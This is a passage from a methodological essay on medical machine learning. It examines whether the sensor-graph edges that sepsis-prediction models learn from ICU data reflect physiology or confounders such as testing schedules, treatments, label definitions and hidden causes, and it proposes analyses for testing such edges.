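Suppose the edge from respiration rate to potassium passes every check so far. Swapping its weight changes the predicted risk, it reappears in all 20 retrained models, and its average differs between patients with and without sepsis by more than chance would produce. A link between breathing and potassium in the body would explain these results, but so would the staff's testing habits, a treatment, the rule that defines sepsis in the data, or a cause that nobody measured. For some other pairs of sensors, a formula relating their values would be enough to explain the edge.

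### When and why staff measure

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, compared how well the timing of a laboratory test and its result predict a patient's survival. They used the records of 669,452 patients seen at two Boston hospitals within one year and studied 272 types of test. For each patient and type of test, they picked one test from that year at random and tried to predict whether the patient would be alive three years after the year ended. All their models included age, sex and race. Some added the test's result, while others added only the hour of the day, the day of the week and, for patients with an earlier test of the same type, the time since that test.

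For 233 of the 272 tests, an order for the test was by itself associated with survival. Usually it was associated with lower survival, but for 22 tests it was associated with higher survival. These included cholesterol and prostate tests, which people often get at routine check-ups. When the models used two consecutive tests, timing or results improved the prediction for 174 types of test, and timing predicted better than results for 118 of them (68%).

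Patients with a normal white blood cell count at four in the morning had a lower survival rate (85.4%) than patients with an abnormally high count at four in the afternoon (91.4%). Doctors rarely order blood tests in the middle of the night unless they are worried about a patient, so the time of a test reflects their judgement.

The result predicted survival better than the timing for lactate and for one of the two blood potassium tests in the study, but the timing predicted it better for the other potassium test. Agniel and colleagues deliberately used simple models with one type of test at a time, and their patients included outpatients. A test at four in the morning partly indicates that the patient is in hospital, which explained some but not all of the effect of timing. Everyone in intensive care is in hospital, and many units draw blood on a fixed morning schedule, so the hour of a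 test is probably less informative there, though the time between tests may still be very informative.

Raindrop sets each edge weight by averaging attention weights across readings, so the edge weight depends partly on when the readings were taken. Suppose a patient's lactate is high for six hours and normal for the next 18. Suppose also that the attention weight from lactate to blood pressure is 0.8 for a high reading and 0.4 for a normal one. The table shows the average under two testing schedules.

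| Schedule | High readings | Normal readings | Average attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every two hours throughout | 3 | 9 | 0.50 |
| Hourly while lactate is high, then every six hours | 6 | 3 | 0.67 |

The illness is the same in both rows, but the edge is a third stronger when staff test more often during the dangerous period. The difference of 0.17 is almost three times the difference an edge needed to pass the corrected significance test in the earlier example with 173 septic patients. If staff watch patients more closely when they suspect sepsis, the extra testing could make many edges that leave laboratory tests differ between the groups.

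Laboratories also report many tests in panels. A standard blood panel might include potassium, chloride, bicarbonate, urea nitrogen, creatinine and glucose. If seven vital signs have readings in the same hour, attention is divided among 13 sensors, and an equal share is 1/13, or about 0.08. If lactate is ordered on its own, attention is divided among only lactate and the seven vital signs, and an equal share is 1/8, or about 0.13. Lactate's outgoing edges would then be about 60% stronger than potassium's, even if the model treated all readings as equally important. If a hospital added lactate to its standard panel, the graph would change even if the patients were the same.

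Zhang and colleagues tested whether Raindrop performs better when its inputs indicate which readings are missing. They attached a marker to each input that showed whether staff had taken a reading, and AUROC on P19 rose by 1.2 points, less than the standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs of the original model. The original model could already infer much of the pattern of missing readings from the zeros that replace them, so the small gain does not show that this pattern carries little information about sepsis. Zheng and colleagues' model scored 89.0 on P19 from the pattern of readings alone, which suggests that the pattern is informative.

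### Arithmetic between sensors

At least 13 of the 34 sensors in P19 are calculated from other sensors or are second measurements of the same thing, according to the PhysioNet (2019) variable list.

| Sensors | Relationship |
|---|---|
| Systolic, diastolic and mean pressure | mean ≈ ⅓ systolic + ⅔ diastolic |
| pH, arterial carbon dioxide, bicarbonate | pH = 6.1 + log₁₀(bicarbonate / (0.03 × carbon dioxide)) |
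| Base excess, bicarbonate, pH | base excess ≈ 0.93 × (bicarbonate − 24.4 + 14.8 × (pH − 7.4)) |
| Direct and total bilirubin | total = direct + indirect |
| Haematocrit and haemoglobin | haematocrit in % ≈ 3 × haemoglobin in g/dL |
| Pulse oximetry and arterial oxygen saturation | two measurements of oxygen saturation |

Base excess measures how far the blood has shifted towards acid or alkali, apart from the effect of breathing. Blood gas analysers calculate it from bicarbonate and pH. For a patient with a bicarbonate of 18 and a pH of 7.30, it is about 0.93 × (−6.4 − 1.48), or −7.3. A model that predicts base excess from the other two values has learned the analyser's formula. The edges between these variables may be strong, stable and faithful, and a doctor would find them sensible, but they contain no new information about the patient.

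The groups in the table account for 24 of the 1,122 possible edges between different sensors if bicarbonate, base excess, pH and carbon dioxide count as one group. These edges matter most in models that learn by forecasting or reconstructing readings, such as GARLIC, because a formula is the easiest way to fill in a missing value. Raindrop's first layer doesn't compare two sensors' values, so an arithmetic relationship between sensors doesn't directly strengthen an edge there, but it does make edges interchangeable, as in the blood pressure example. There are three pressure nodes and two saturation nodes, so the edge from systolic pressure to arterial oxygen saturation that Zhang and colleagues highlighted is one of six that could carry much the same information.

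Researchers can find these relationships before training by reading the variable list, which is easier than explaining them afterwards. They can then drop the calculated sensors or treat each group as one sensor.

### Treatments that move several sensors

Insulin lowers glucose and moves potassium and phosphate into cells. If a nurse starts an insulin infusion, all three values may fall within hours. A model that receives these values but no record of the infusion can use falling glucose to predict falling potassium, so an edge from glucose to potassium is useful for prediction. Giving the patient sugar wouldn't reproduce the pattern in the same way, because the insulin caused both changes.

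Other treatments have similar effects on the data. A large infusion of salt solution dilutes haemoglobin and raises chloride. Norepinephrine, a drug that narrows blood vessels, raises systolic, diastolic and mean blood pressure. PhysioNet's list of variables for P19 includes the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes, which staff often set, but no drugs, fluids or other ventilator settings.

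Mechanical ventilation could explain the edge from respiration rate to potassium. Staff set a minimum rate on the ventilator, so the recorded respiration rate may reflect their decision more than the patient's condition. They may also order blood tests after changing the settings. If more of the septic patients are on ventilators, ventilation could make the edge differ between them and the non-septic patients.

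Treatment can also hide a relationship between two variables. Suppose a patient's circulation is failing, and staff keep raising the norepinephrine dose to hold mean arterial pressure at 65 mmHg. Pressure stays flat while lactate climbs. A model that isn't given the dose would find almost no relationship between pressure and lactate in this patient, even though the failing circulation is causing both the rise in lactate and the need for more norepinephrine.

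### How the sepsis label shapes the graph

The sepsis label in P19 requires both a suspected infection and a two-point rise in the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score. Reyna and colleagues counted an infection as suspected if a blood culture followed intravenous antibiotics within 24 hours, or if antibiotics followed a culture within 72 hours. In either case, the antibiotics had to continue for at least 72 hours. The SOFA rise can come up to 24 hours before the suspicion of infection or up to 12 hours after it. The label turns positive six hours before the suspicion or the SOFA rise, whichever comes first.

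Suppose a patient's creatinine rises from 1.0 to 2.1 at hour 20, which alone adds two points under the scoring table in *The SOFA score*. A doctor orders a blood culture at hour 30 and an hour later starts antibiotics that continue for four days. The rule puts the onset of sepsis at hour 20, so the label is positive from hour 14. An identical patient would have counted as not septic if the doctor had blamed the same signs on dehydration and ordered no culture, or had stopped the antibiotics after two days.

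Five P19 sensors are used to calculate the SOFA score: mean arterial pressure, bilirubin, platelets, creatinine and the fraction of inspired oxygen. The score also uses arterial oxygen pressure and a coma scale, neither of which is in P19, and gives points for drugs that raise blood pressure. Of the 1,122 possible edges between different sensors, 310 start or end at one of the five. Such an edge may help the model predict the score, which would be a sensible way to predict the label, but clinicians would learn little from it about sepsis beyond its definition.

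The highlighted edge from systolic pressure to arterial oxygen saturation includes none of the five, but systolic pressure tracks mean pressure and oxygen saturation tracks oxygen pressure, both of which are parts of the score. The edge from respiration rate to potassium has a weaker connection to the definition. Kidney failure raises creatinine, which adds SOFA points, and often raises potassium too.

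Predicting the label several hours ahead reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a creatinine value that is already rising will probably keep rising. Researchers also have to state where they cut off each record, because readings from after the first culture or antibiotic would give the model information about how staff responded to suspected sepsis.

How much models depend on such responses has to be measured. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a widely used commercial model on 198,494 hospital visits. The model had an AUROC of 0.89 for sepsis as defined by SOFA and suspected infection. Counting only predictions made before staff first ordered a lactate test lowered the AUROC to 0.75. Counting only predictions made before staff ordered cultures or antibiotics did not lower it, although these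 orders are part of the definition.

This is mixed evidence for the worry about labels. The fall in AUROC before lactate orders suggests that the model benefits from signs that staff are already concerned. But AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38 in the same comparison, probably because the restriction also changed which patients were in the test, and that change could explain some of the fall in AUROC. The commercial model also uses drugs and procedures as inputs, so the result may not carry over to models trained on P19.

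Researchers who agree on the definition of sepsis can still disagree about when it starts. *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* (Cohen, Foster and colleagues, 2024) trained three types of model on MIMIC-III with three onset rules: the rise in SOFA, the suspicion of infection, or whichever came first, as in P19. The number of septic admissions ranged from 867 to 2,178, depending on the rule. The table shows the AUROC of two of the models, before and after applying the same strict exclusions under every rule.

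| Onset rule | Decision trees | Decision trees, strict exclusions | Recurrent network | Recurrent network, strict exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in SOFA | 83.2 | 83.2 | 80.5 | 79.6 |
| Suspected infection | 86.9 | 85.1 | 85.6 | 80.5 |
| Whichever came first | 82.9 | 82.9 | 79.3 | 79.3 |

For the recurrent network, most of the second rule's advantage disappeared once the exclusions matched. The rule had helped mainly by changing which patients remained after the researchers removed early cases. Cohen and colleagues didn't study graphs, but a class-difference graph compares the same groups and could change for the same reason.

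Hospitals may not have the data to apply the same definition of sepsis. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* uses records from Berlin that contain no blood cultures, so it infers suspected infection from at least three days of antibiotics. *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders* describes sepsis labels assigned after the fact as hard to replicate. If an edge learned from P19 is not learned from the Berlin data, the patients may differ, or sepsis may be defined differently.

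### Hidden causes and selected patients

An edge can connect two sensors because something else affects both, even if neither affects the other. Acid build-up in the blood is a plausible shared cause of changes in respiration rate and potassium. The body responds to acid by breathing faster, and acid tends to push potassium out of cells. P19 includes pH, but most patients and hours have no reading, so the model often has no direct measure of the acid.

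Take 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have an acid build-up that nobody has measured. In this invented example, breathing has no effect on potassium.

| | Patients | Breathe fast | High potassium if breathing fast | High potassium if breathing normally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acid build-up | 200 | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| No acid build-up | 800 | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| All patients | 1,000 | 32% | 35% | 13% |

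Within each group, fast breathing is unrelated to potassium. Among all patients, fast breathers are nearly three times as likely to have high potassium, because half of them have the acid build-up and only 6% of the others do. A model that has to estimate potassium without a blood test should use this relationship. But in this example, slowing a patient's breathing would not change their potassium.

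The association also runs in the opposite direction from the mechanism described at the start. Fast breathing by itself tends to lower potassium, but here the patients who breathe fast have higher potassium. A Raindrop edge weight lies between 0 and 1 and has no sign, so the same thick line could accompany either pattern. A doctor who explains the line by the effect of breathing on blood acidity might therefore get the direction of the association wrong.

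If pH were available for everyone, researchers could compare patients with the same pH, and the association in the table would vanish. They can make such comparisons only for causes recorded in the data. The severity of an infection, the patient's pain and the damage from an old illness may all affect several sensors, and P19 has no direct measurements of them.

Selection can create an association between two problems that have no common cause. In a hypothetical hospital with 10,000 patients, 10% have respiratory failure and, independently, 10% have dangerous potassium levels. The intensive-care unit admits all 1,900 patients who have at least one of these problems, and no one else. Of the 1,000 admitted with respiratory failure, 10% have dangerous potassium levels. All of the other 900 do, because dangerous potassium was the only reason to admit them. The two problems are therefore strongly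 negatively associated in intensive care, even though they are independent in the hospital as a whole.

Real admission rules are less strict, so the effect is weaker, but each further exclusion can add to it. Reyna and colleagues excluded patients with fewer than eight hours of intensive-care data and those whose sepsis began within four hours of admission. Both exclusions depend on how ill patients were and how staff treated them.

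### What Granger causality adds

Methods from causal inference make stricter demands on an edge than a neural network does. The best known for time series comes from the economist Clive Granger. Respiration rate Granger-causes potassium if its past values improve the forecast of potassium beyond what potassium's own past and the past of the other sensors already provide. In the simplest version, researchers fit

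potassium now = a × earlier potassium + b × earlier respiration rate + other sensors' past + error

and test whether b differs from zero. They can express the strength as

ln(error variance without respiration rate / error variance with it)

If adding respiration rate reduces the error variance from 0.20 to 0.18, the edge's strength is ln(0.20/0.18), or about 0.11. The comparison with potassium's own past improves on most learned sensor graphs. It prevents an edge from gaining strength merely because both signals drift slowly in the same direction, provided the model describes the drift well.

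To read the result as causation, researchers have to assume that causes come before their effects, that the data include every common cause, that readings are frequent enough to show which change came first, and that the relationships stay the same throughout the stay. Starting a ventilator or a drug infusion violates the last assumption, and intensive-care data often violate the others too.

A hidden cause can produce an edge between two variables if it affects them at different times. Suppose an infection speeds up breathing after one hour and raises lactate after four. Breathing then changes three hours before lactate in every patient, so past respiration rate improves the forecast of lactate, and the test yields an edge from respiration rate to lactate even though the infection caused both changes.

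Sparse sampling can reverse an edge's direction. Suppose potassium starts to rise at one o'clock and slows the heart at two. The monitor records the slow pulse at once, which prompts a doctor to order a blood test. The laboratory reports the high potassium at three. Heart rate changes first in the record, so Granger's test would show that heart rate helps to predict potassium, although potassium was the cause. Filling the gap with the last known potassium value makes this worse, because the filled-in series shows no change until three.

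### What causal discovery can identify

Causal discovery algorithms use patterns among many variables to infer which causal graphs could have produced them. Some allow for hidden causes. The fast causal inference algorithm, for example, marks the end of an edge as uncertain when the data fit several explanations.

An algorithm with data from only two related sensors can't tell whether one affects the other or both share a hidden cause, unless it makes further assumptions. A third variable can help. Suppose kidney damage and recent blood transfusions are unrelated to each other, but both are related to potassium. Among patients with equally high potassium, those without a transfusion are more likely to have kidney damage. This pattern rules out potassium as a cause of kidney damage or transfusions, even if there are hidden causes. It doesn't prove that kidney damage raises potassium, because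 a hidden illness could affect both.

The reasoning assumes that effects don't cancel each other out, which is risky in intensive care. Staff adjust norepinephrine to cancel changes in blood pressure. If they succeed, the pressure hardly varies with the dose, and an algorithm may detect no effect of the drug on blood pressure. The body's regulation of temperature, acidity and salt levels can hide relationships in the same way.

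Most methods for irregularly sampled data assume that the time of a reading is unrelated to its value once earlier readings are taken into account. Informative sampling violates this assumption. For example, a doctor may order a potassium test because of an abnormal heart tracing that isn't in the sensor data.

In recent work on intensive-care data, Lerner and colleagues say that an arrow in StructGP, their model for irregular records, does not by itself imply a causal direction. An arrow from sensor u to sensor v means that the two remain related after the model accounts for the sensors that come before u in its learned ordering. An unmeasured cause can produce such a relationship.

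The ordering doesn't represent time either, because StructGP's filters depend on the square of the time lag and so treat an hour before and an hour after the same. An arrow from mean pressure to creatinine would therefore not show that pressure changes first. Granger's approach also produces graphs with arrows, but their direction does depend on time order.

Lerner and colleagues checked whether StructGP recovers known graphs in simulations, then tested its forecasts on 1,008 patients with septic shock. Their smallest patient model contained creatinine, mean pressure and norepinephrine. Over six hours, its average error was 0.68, compared with 0.88 for a model that treated the three separately. The improvement shows that the three series contain information about each other, but not whether norepinephrine raised the pressure, low pressure led doctors to give norepinephrine, or worsening shock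 affected all three.

Including the drug is still a clear advantage over P19, because researchers can at least ask these questions. The two directions should have opposite signs. If doctors give more of the drug when pressure is low, high doses coincide with low pressures, but once the drug takes effect, a higher dose should be followed by a higher pressure. An edge that merges all time lags can mix these two relationships.

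Liu and colleagues describe MTFP-DG's hourly graphs as summaries of associations that support prediction, and they tested the model by its forecasts on five medical datasets. They also point to network physiology, the study of how organ systems interact, in which researchers have measured the transfer of information between signals with regression models related to Granger's. Wang and colleagues tested GARLIC's explanations by removing readings and retraining. These checks address forecasting or the usefulness of readings, so any of them could give a good result even when an edge comes from treatment or measurement habits.

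### Analyses that separate the explanations

Researchers can distinguish many of these explanations by changing one feature of the data at a time, retraining the model and measuring the class difference again. The table gives an invented example for the edge from respiration rate to potassium. In the third row, potassium results are swapped only between patients with the same label and number of potassium tests, and each patient's test times stay the same.

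| Change to the data | Difference between septic and other patients (invented) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Replace every reading with the same value, but keep the times | 0.01 |
| Exchange potassium results between similar patients | 0.06 |
| Keep only patients who breathe without a ventilator | 0.02 |

The model in the second row receives only the times when staff took measurements. It produces a difference of 0.01, so timing alone explains little of this edge. If it had produced the full 0.06, timing alone could have explained the difference, though the original model might still have used the measured values. Researchers should also report how well this model predicts sepsis, because a difference between groups is hard to interpret if the model can't predict anything.

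Exchanging the potassium results breaks any link between a patient's breathing and that patient's potassium, but preserves the timing and the typical potassium values in each group. The difference stays at 0.06, so the model doesn't need that link to produce it. This result is almost guaranteed for a first-layer Raindrop edge, because the formula hardly uses the receiving sensor's values. The test is more informative for models such as WaveGNN, which use both sensors' readings to compute an edge. Researchers should make the exchanges separately in the training and test data, so that no test patient's results enter the training set.

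A complete shuffle, in which any patient can receive any other patient's values, removes the differences in values between the groups and keeps only the timing. The model in the second row does much the same, but with constant values instead of realistic ones. If the two approaches give different results, the constant values may have made the model behave unusually.

The last row suggests that ventilated patients produce most of the difference. Researchers can't run this analysis on P19, which doesn't record who was on a ventilator, but MIMIC-IV contains ventilator settings, drugs and fluids. They can also add these treatments to the model as extra sensors and check whether the original edge weakens. Neither approach fully corrects for treatment. Patients without a ventilator are usually less ill, so restricting the analysis to them changes the severity of illness as well as the treatment.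 Doctors adjust drug doses in response to earlier readings, so the new edges will partly reflect how doctors make decisions.

Researchers can test the influence of the label by rebuilding it. They could apply each of the three onset rules that Cohen and colleagues compared, with the same exclusions, and see whether the edge still differs between the groups. If the edge involves creatinine, they could leave creatinine out of the SOFA score before assigning the labels. If the edge then disappears and enough patients still have the label, the edge probably reflected the label's definition.

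Data from a second hospital can reveal local habits, because staff there may order different panels, use other treatment protocols and record data differently. In the 2019 competition, for example, Reyna and colleagues kept the third hospital system's data hidden from the competitors, and most algorithms did much worse there, particularly those that had learned how a specific hospital collected data. On the competition's score, which rewarded early alarms and penalised late or false ones, algorithms that did well in the two familiar systems were no more likely than others to do well in the third (rank correlations of −0.03 and 0.01).

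The AUROC rankings, by contrast, agreed closely across hospitals, with correlations of about 0.94 and 0.95, possibly because AUROC does not depend on the threshold for raising an alarm, and a threshold chosen for one hospital may not suit another. A model that ranks patients well in a new hospital may still have learned relationships that do not hold there, so researchers have to compare the graphs themselves.

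A first test needs no new data, because PhysioNet published the P19 records in two sets, with 20,336 patients from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston and 20,000 from Emory University Hospital. Training Raindrop separately on each set would show whether the edge from respiration rate to potassium differs between septic and other patients at both hospitals. If the difference appears at only one, local practice is a likely explanation, although the patients may also differ. If it appears at both, habits specific to one hospital are a less likely explanation, but the difference could still come from things the two sets share, such as the label rule, the arithmetic between sensors and many standard treatments.

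## From an edge to a confirmed finding

Researchers usually support learned edges by taking the strongest ones in the finished graph and explaining them with medical knowledge. This is quicker than testing an edge at a second hospital.

### Explanations written after the result

Liu and colleagues offer a physiological explanation for a link between blood urea nitrogen and lactate in MTFP-DG. Urea nitrogen rises when the kidneys fail, and in their account lactate rises too because failing kidneys clear less of it. That is reasonable, but failing circulation would explain the link equally well. Reduced blood flow to the kidneys raises urea, and reduced oxygen supply to the tissues raises lactate. Liu and colleagues call their edges "associative (non-causal)" and say the edges can support hypothesis-generating explanations.

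Joshi and Hauskrecht examined a CVTA forecast for a patient whose lactate rose from 16.96 to 22.42 mmol/L, about ten times the upper limit of normal. The model predicted 21.33. They listed the eight variables with the highest attention weights and found a reason for each.

| Variable | Attention weight | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Bicarbonate | 0.221 | buffers the acid that comes with lactate |
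| Lactate | 0.165 | the next value resembles the last |
| Respiration rate | 0.110 | faster breathing compensates for acid |
| Troponin T | 0.077 | heart injury reduces blood flow |
| Platelets | 0.064 | severe illness disturbs the smallest blood vessels |
| ALT (a liver enzyme) | 0.059 | the liver clears lactate |
| Arterial carbon dioxide | 0.038 | faster breathing compensates for acid |
| Inspired oxygen | 0.036 | staff are concerned about oxygen supply |

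With 37 variables, an equal share would be 0.027, so the last two weights are barely above average. Blood pressure, pH and creatinine are not on the list, though a doctor could explain their presence at least as easily. The patient's high lactate also can't have caused this pattern, because CVTA's attention weights depend only on which variables were measured and when.

Joshi and Hauskrecht did find one link surprising, between albumin and PTT, a measure of how long blood takes to clot. They suggest it may come from limited data or an unobserved common cause. But the liver makes both albumin and most clotting factors, which could explain this link too. No link can count against the model if researchers treat the expected ones as evidence for it and blame the data for the rest.

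Hajisafi and colleagues make a broader claim about WaveGNN, writing in the abstract of their December 2025 revision that the learned graphs align well with known physiological structures. Supporting that claim requires a list of known links, fixed before training, and an estimate of how many edges would match the list by chance. If the list covered 40% of all sensor pairs, 8 of the 20 strongest edges in a graph would match by chance on average. Ten matches would therefore mean little, whereas 13 or more would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

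### Why almost any edge has an explanation

All the organs share one bloodstream, and severe illness disturbs many of them at once. Suppose medical textbooks describe a direct effect for one in five ordered pairs of P19 sensors, scattered at random. An explanation may also go through an intermediate sensor, such as from heart rate to blood pressure and from there to lactate. For any pair, there are 32 possible intermediates, and each works with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The share of pairs that someone could explain directly or with one intermediate is then

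1 − 0.8 × 0.96³² ≈ 78%

With two intermediates, the share is nearly 100%. The one-in-five figure is invented, but the share rises quickly from any similar starting value.

An expert's explanation of an edge is therefore weak evidence that the edge is real. If experts can explain 95% of real links and 85% of spurious ones, an explanation raises an edge's chance of being real from 10% to only 11%.

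Researchers can measure how well experts distinguish the model's edges from random ones. They pair each strong edge in the graph with a random edge that starts at the same sensor but ends at a different one, leaving out edges between sensors that a formula connects. Keeping the starting sensor the same prevents experts from choosing an edge merely because it involves a familiar variable. The experts then say which edge in each pair came from the model. With 16 pairs, someone guessing would get 13 or more right only about 1% of the time.

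If experts instead rate each edge separately, the study needs more edges. Researchers would need about 80 real edges and 80 random ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if experts accept 80% of the real edges and 60% of the random ones.

Even a clear success would show only that the graph as a whole agrees with what experts already believe. It wouldn't confirm any particular edge, and the experts could easily reject a genuinely new link.

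### Reviews by language models and doctors

Wang and colleagues asked five large language models to judge the 16 edges they listed from GARLIC's averaged sepsis graph.

| Language model | Edges judged unreasonable | Edges judged unclear | Edges judged reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 2 | 14 |
| ChatGPT o3 | 1 | 2 | 13 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1 | 2 | 13 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 3 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0 | 5 | 11 |

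All five models accepted nine of the edges, and four of the five models accepted another three. Of the 80 judgements, 64 (80%) were "reasonable" and only two were "unreasonable".

The instructions made it easy to accept an edge. They told the models to answer "reasonable" if an edge was plausible through any direct, indirect, partial or synergistic mechanism, and they explicitly allowed pathways with several steps, feedback and clinical decisions. An edge was "unreasonable" only if it contradicted established understanding. The prompt also didn't state whether each edge's weight was positive or negative, although GARLIC's weights can be negative. A language model could therefore accept the edge from heart rate to mean pressure by explaining why pressure rises with heart rate, when the learned relationship was that it falls.

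The review included no random edges, so 80% could be the rate at which these models accept any pair of intensive-care variables. Agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they learned from much the same medical texts. Wang and colleagues could easily find the base rate by running the same prompt on all 1,122 possible edges between different sensors. They present the models as substitutes for experts and call "rigorous validation by human medical experts" an important direction for future work.

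Evaluations by human experts need the same control. Liu and colleagues asked two intensive-care specialists to judge MTFP-DG's explanations for 30 patients. Each explanation combined the forecasts with the strongest edges of the patient's averaged graph. Both doctors found 16 explanations plausible, both rejected 8, and they disagreed on 6. They agreed on 80% of the explanations, compared with about 54% expected by chance, so they partly shared a standard.

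On average, the doctors accepted 63% of the explanations. That figure is hard to interpret because the study had no explanations built from random edges for comparison. The doctors also saw the forecasts, and a sensible forecast may have made the edges beside it look more convincing. Liu and colleagues describe the study as a pilot that does not establish causes or clinical benefit, and recommend a larger, preregistered study at several centres.

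### How explanations affect clinicians

Researchers disagree about whether clinicians should see such explanations. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that current methods can't reliably justify a decision about an individual patient. A heat map can mark the part of an X-ray that influenced a model, but the doctor has to guess what in that part mattered, and may assume the model noticed what a doctor would. Ghassemi and her colleagues would instead rely on thorough validation of a model's performance, and see explanations mainly as a tool for developers looking for faults.

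Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that validation alone can't prevent clinicians from losing control over decisions. A model that performs well on average can still be wrong about a particular patient, and clinicians need a way to notice when it is. This is a good reason to want explanations, but it supports using the available ones only if they help clinicians notice errors.

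Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure and asked about pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease as possible causes. Some clinicians saw only a model's predictions, while others also saw heat maps on the chest X-rays. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models.

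| What clinicians saw | Change in diagnostic accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

Clinicians' accuracy without a model was 73.0%. The biased model lowered it by eleven points, and adding heat maps recovered only about two of those, an improvement that was not statistically significant. Clinicians mostly failed to notice from the explanations that the model was using the wrong information.

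In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues tested two kinds of explanation on 220 physicians who read chest X-rays. One kind marked the relevant area of the patient's image, and the other showed similar images from earlier cases. When the model's advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with marked areas and 85.3% with similar images. When the advice was wrong, marked areas gave no such advantage, and physicians were right only 23.6% of the time with them and 26.1% with similar images.

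Clinicians' opinions of an explanation are not enough to establish whether it is useful. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses for patients with sepsis. A model's recommendation influenced the doses, but adding an explanation did not increase its influence. The doctors' reports of how useful the explanation was did not correlate with how much it affected their choices.

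These studies used heat maps and other simple explanations, so the results may not carry over to sensor graphs. If anything, I expect graphs to be worse at exposing a faulty model. A heat map can be visibly wrong, for example when it highlights a shoulder in a case of pneumonia, but an edge between two vital signs rarely looks wrong.

### The potassium edge as a test case

Zhang and colleagues warned that observations such as the edge from respiration rate to potassium "could be biased and still need confirmation" from healthcare professionals. But a professional's opinion would only add another explanation after the fact, so the confirmation has to come from data. Five steps could provide it, and the inquiry could end at any of them.

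Researchers first have to turn the edge into a claim that data could contradict, because Raindrop's edge has no sign, size or delay. One possible claim is that when adults who breathe without a ventilator take 10 more breaths a minute, their potassium six hours later is at least 0.2 mmol/L lower than it would otherwise have been, and that this difference is larger in patients who are developing sepsis. (The normal range is about 3.5 to 5.0 mmol/L.) Researchers should register the claim before they look at new data. If they can't agree on a claim that data could contradict, the inquiry ends here, and the edge remains a description of one model.

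The next step is to look up what physiologists already know about how fast breathing affects potassium, because an edge without a sign would fit either a rise or a fall. In *Plasma potassium response to acute respiratory alkalosis* (Krapf, Caduff and colleagues, 1995), volunteers breathed hard for 20 or 35 minutes. Their potassium rose by about 0.3 mmol/L and dropped below its starting level only after they stopped, although the effect of fast breathing on blood acidity predicts a fall. The paper attributes the rise to adrenaline-like hormones, since a drug that blocks some of their effects abolished it.

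The search should also cover treatments. Doctors give salbutamol to wheezing patients and furosemide to patients with fluid in the lungs. Both groups tend to breathe fast and both drugs lower potassium, so the treatments could explain a link between fast breathing and low potassium. The inquiry would end at this step if earlier experiments had already ruled out an effect of the stated size in similar patients. Experiments in which volunteers breathed hard for half an hour can't rule out an effect over six hours of critical illness. The lack of a known mechanism shouldn't end the inquiry either, because a real discovery might also lack one.

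### Repeating the edge elsewhere

The third step is to retrain the model with other seeds and on patients from another hospital. Liu and colleagues did something similar for whole graphs. They compared the strongest 10% of MTFP-DG's edge weights across five runs and found an average Jaccard index of 0.78 to 0.83, depending on the dataset. Two random selections would score about 0.05. These graphs are far more stable than GARLIC's appear to be.

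Liu and colleagues then compared the graphs from P12 and MIMIC-III for 19 variables that both datasets contain. The weights correlated at 0.72, which they interpret as a sign of "genuine physiological co-variation" across independent databases. But the databases are not independent, because the organisers of the 2012 competition took P12's records from MIMIC-II, the predecessor of MIMIC-III at the same Boston hospital. The two datasets therefore probably share many patients, as well as laboratory and staff habits.

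The comparison also used whole matrices, including each sensor's weight on itself. If those weights were about 0.17 in both datasets, and all the others varied around 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the correlation would be about 0.7 even if the weights between different sensors were uncorrelated across the datasets. The 19 variables are 18 laboratory results and urine output, so the comparison doesn't cover respiration rate.

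Researchers could test the potassium edge on the Emory half of P19 and then on eICU, a database from hospitals across the United States that Liu and colleagues also used. Because this is now the only edge under test, its difference between septic and other patients only has to exceed about two standard errors, not the 4.1 required when it was one of 1,156 edges. Researchers should stop pursuing the edge if the new data rule out a difference even half as large as the original one. If the confidence interval is wide and includes zero, the result is inconclusive and they need more patients.

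### An ordinary statistical model

The fourth step leaves the neural network behind. Researchers can fit a regression to the potassium results themselves:

next potassium = a + b × respiration rate + c × sepsis + d × (respiration rate × sepsis) + adjustments + error

Sepsis is 1 for patients who later receive the label and 0 for the others. The relationship is b in patients without sepsis and b + d in patients with sepsis. If b is −0.01 and d is −0.02, an increase of ten breaths a minute is associated with potassium that is 0.1 lower in the first group and 0.3 lower in the second. The closest ordinary counterpart to a difference between the groups' graphs is d.

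The analysis should adjust for earlier potassium, kidney function, drugs, fluids, dialysis and the time since the last potassium test. It should also adjust for pH measured before the respiration reading, because an existing build-up of acid can affect both breathing and potassium. It should not adjust for any later pH, because if breathing changes potassium by changing the acidity of the blood, that would remove the effect the researchers are looking for. The analysis needs a database that records treatments, such as MIMIC-IV.

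The table gives an invented result for patients without sepsis.

| Adjustments | Difference in potassium for 10 more breaths a minute, mmol/L (invented) |
|---|---|
| None | +0.25 |
| Earlier potassium | +0.12 |
| Also earlier pH and kidney function | +0.03 |
| Also treatments and testing | 0.00 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) |

If the claim were true, the difference would be −0.2 or lower. The final interval excludes values that low, so the inquiry would end for these patients. A similar result in patients with sepsis would end it altogether.

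The regression can use only the potassium tests that staff chose to order. Researchers can partly correct for this by estimating each patient's probability of being tested and giving more weight to tested patients whose probability was low. A patient with a probability of 0.25 would count four times. This works only if the records contain the reasons for ordering the test.

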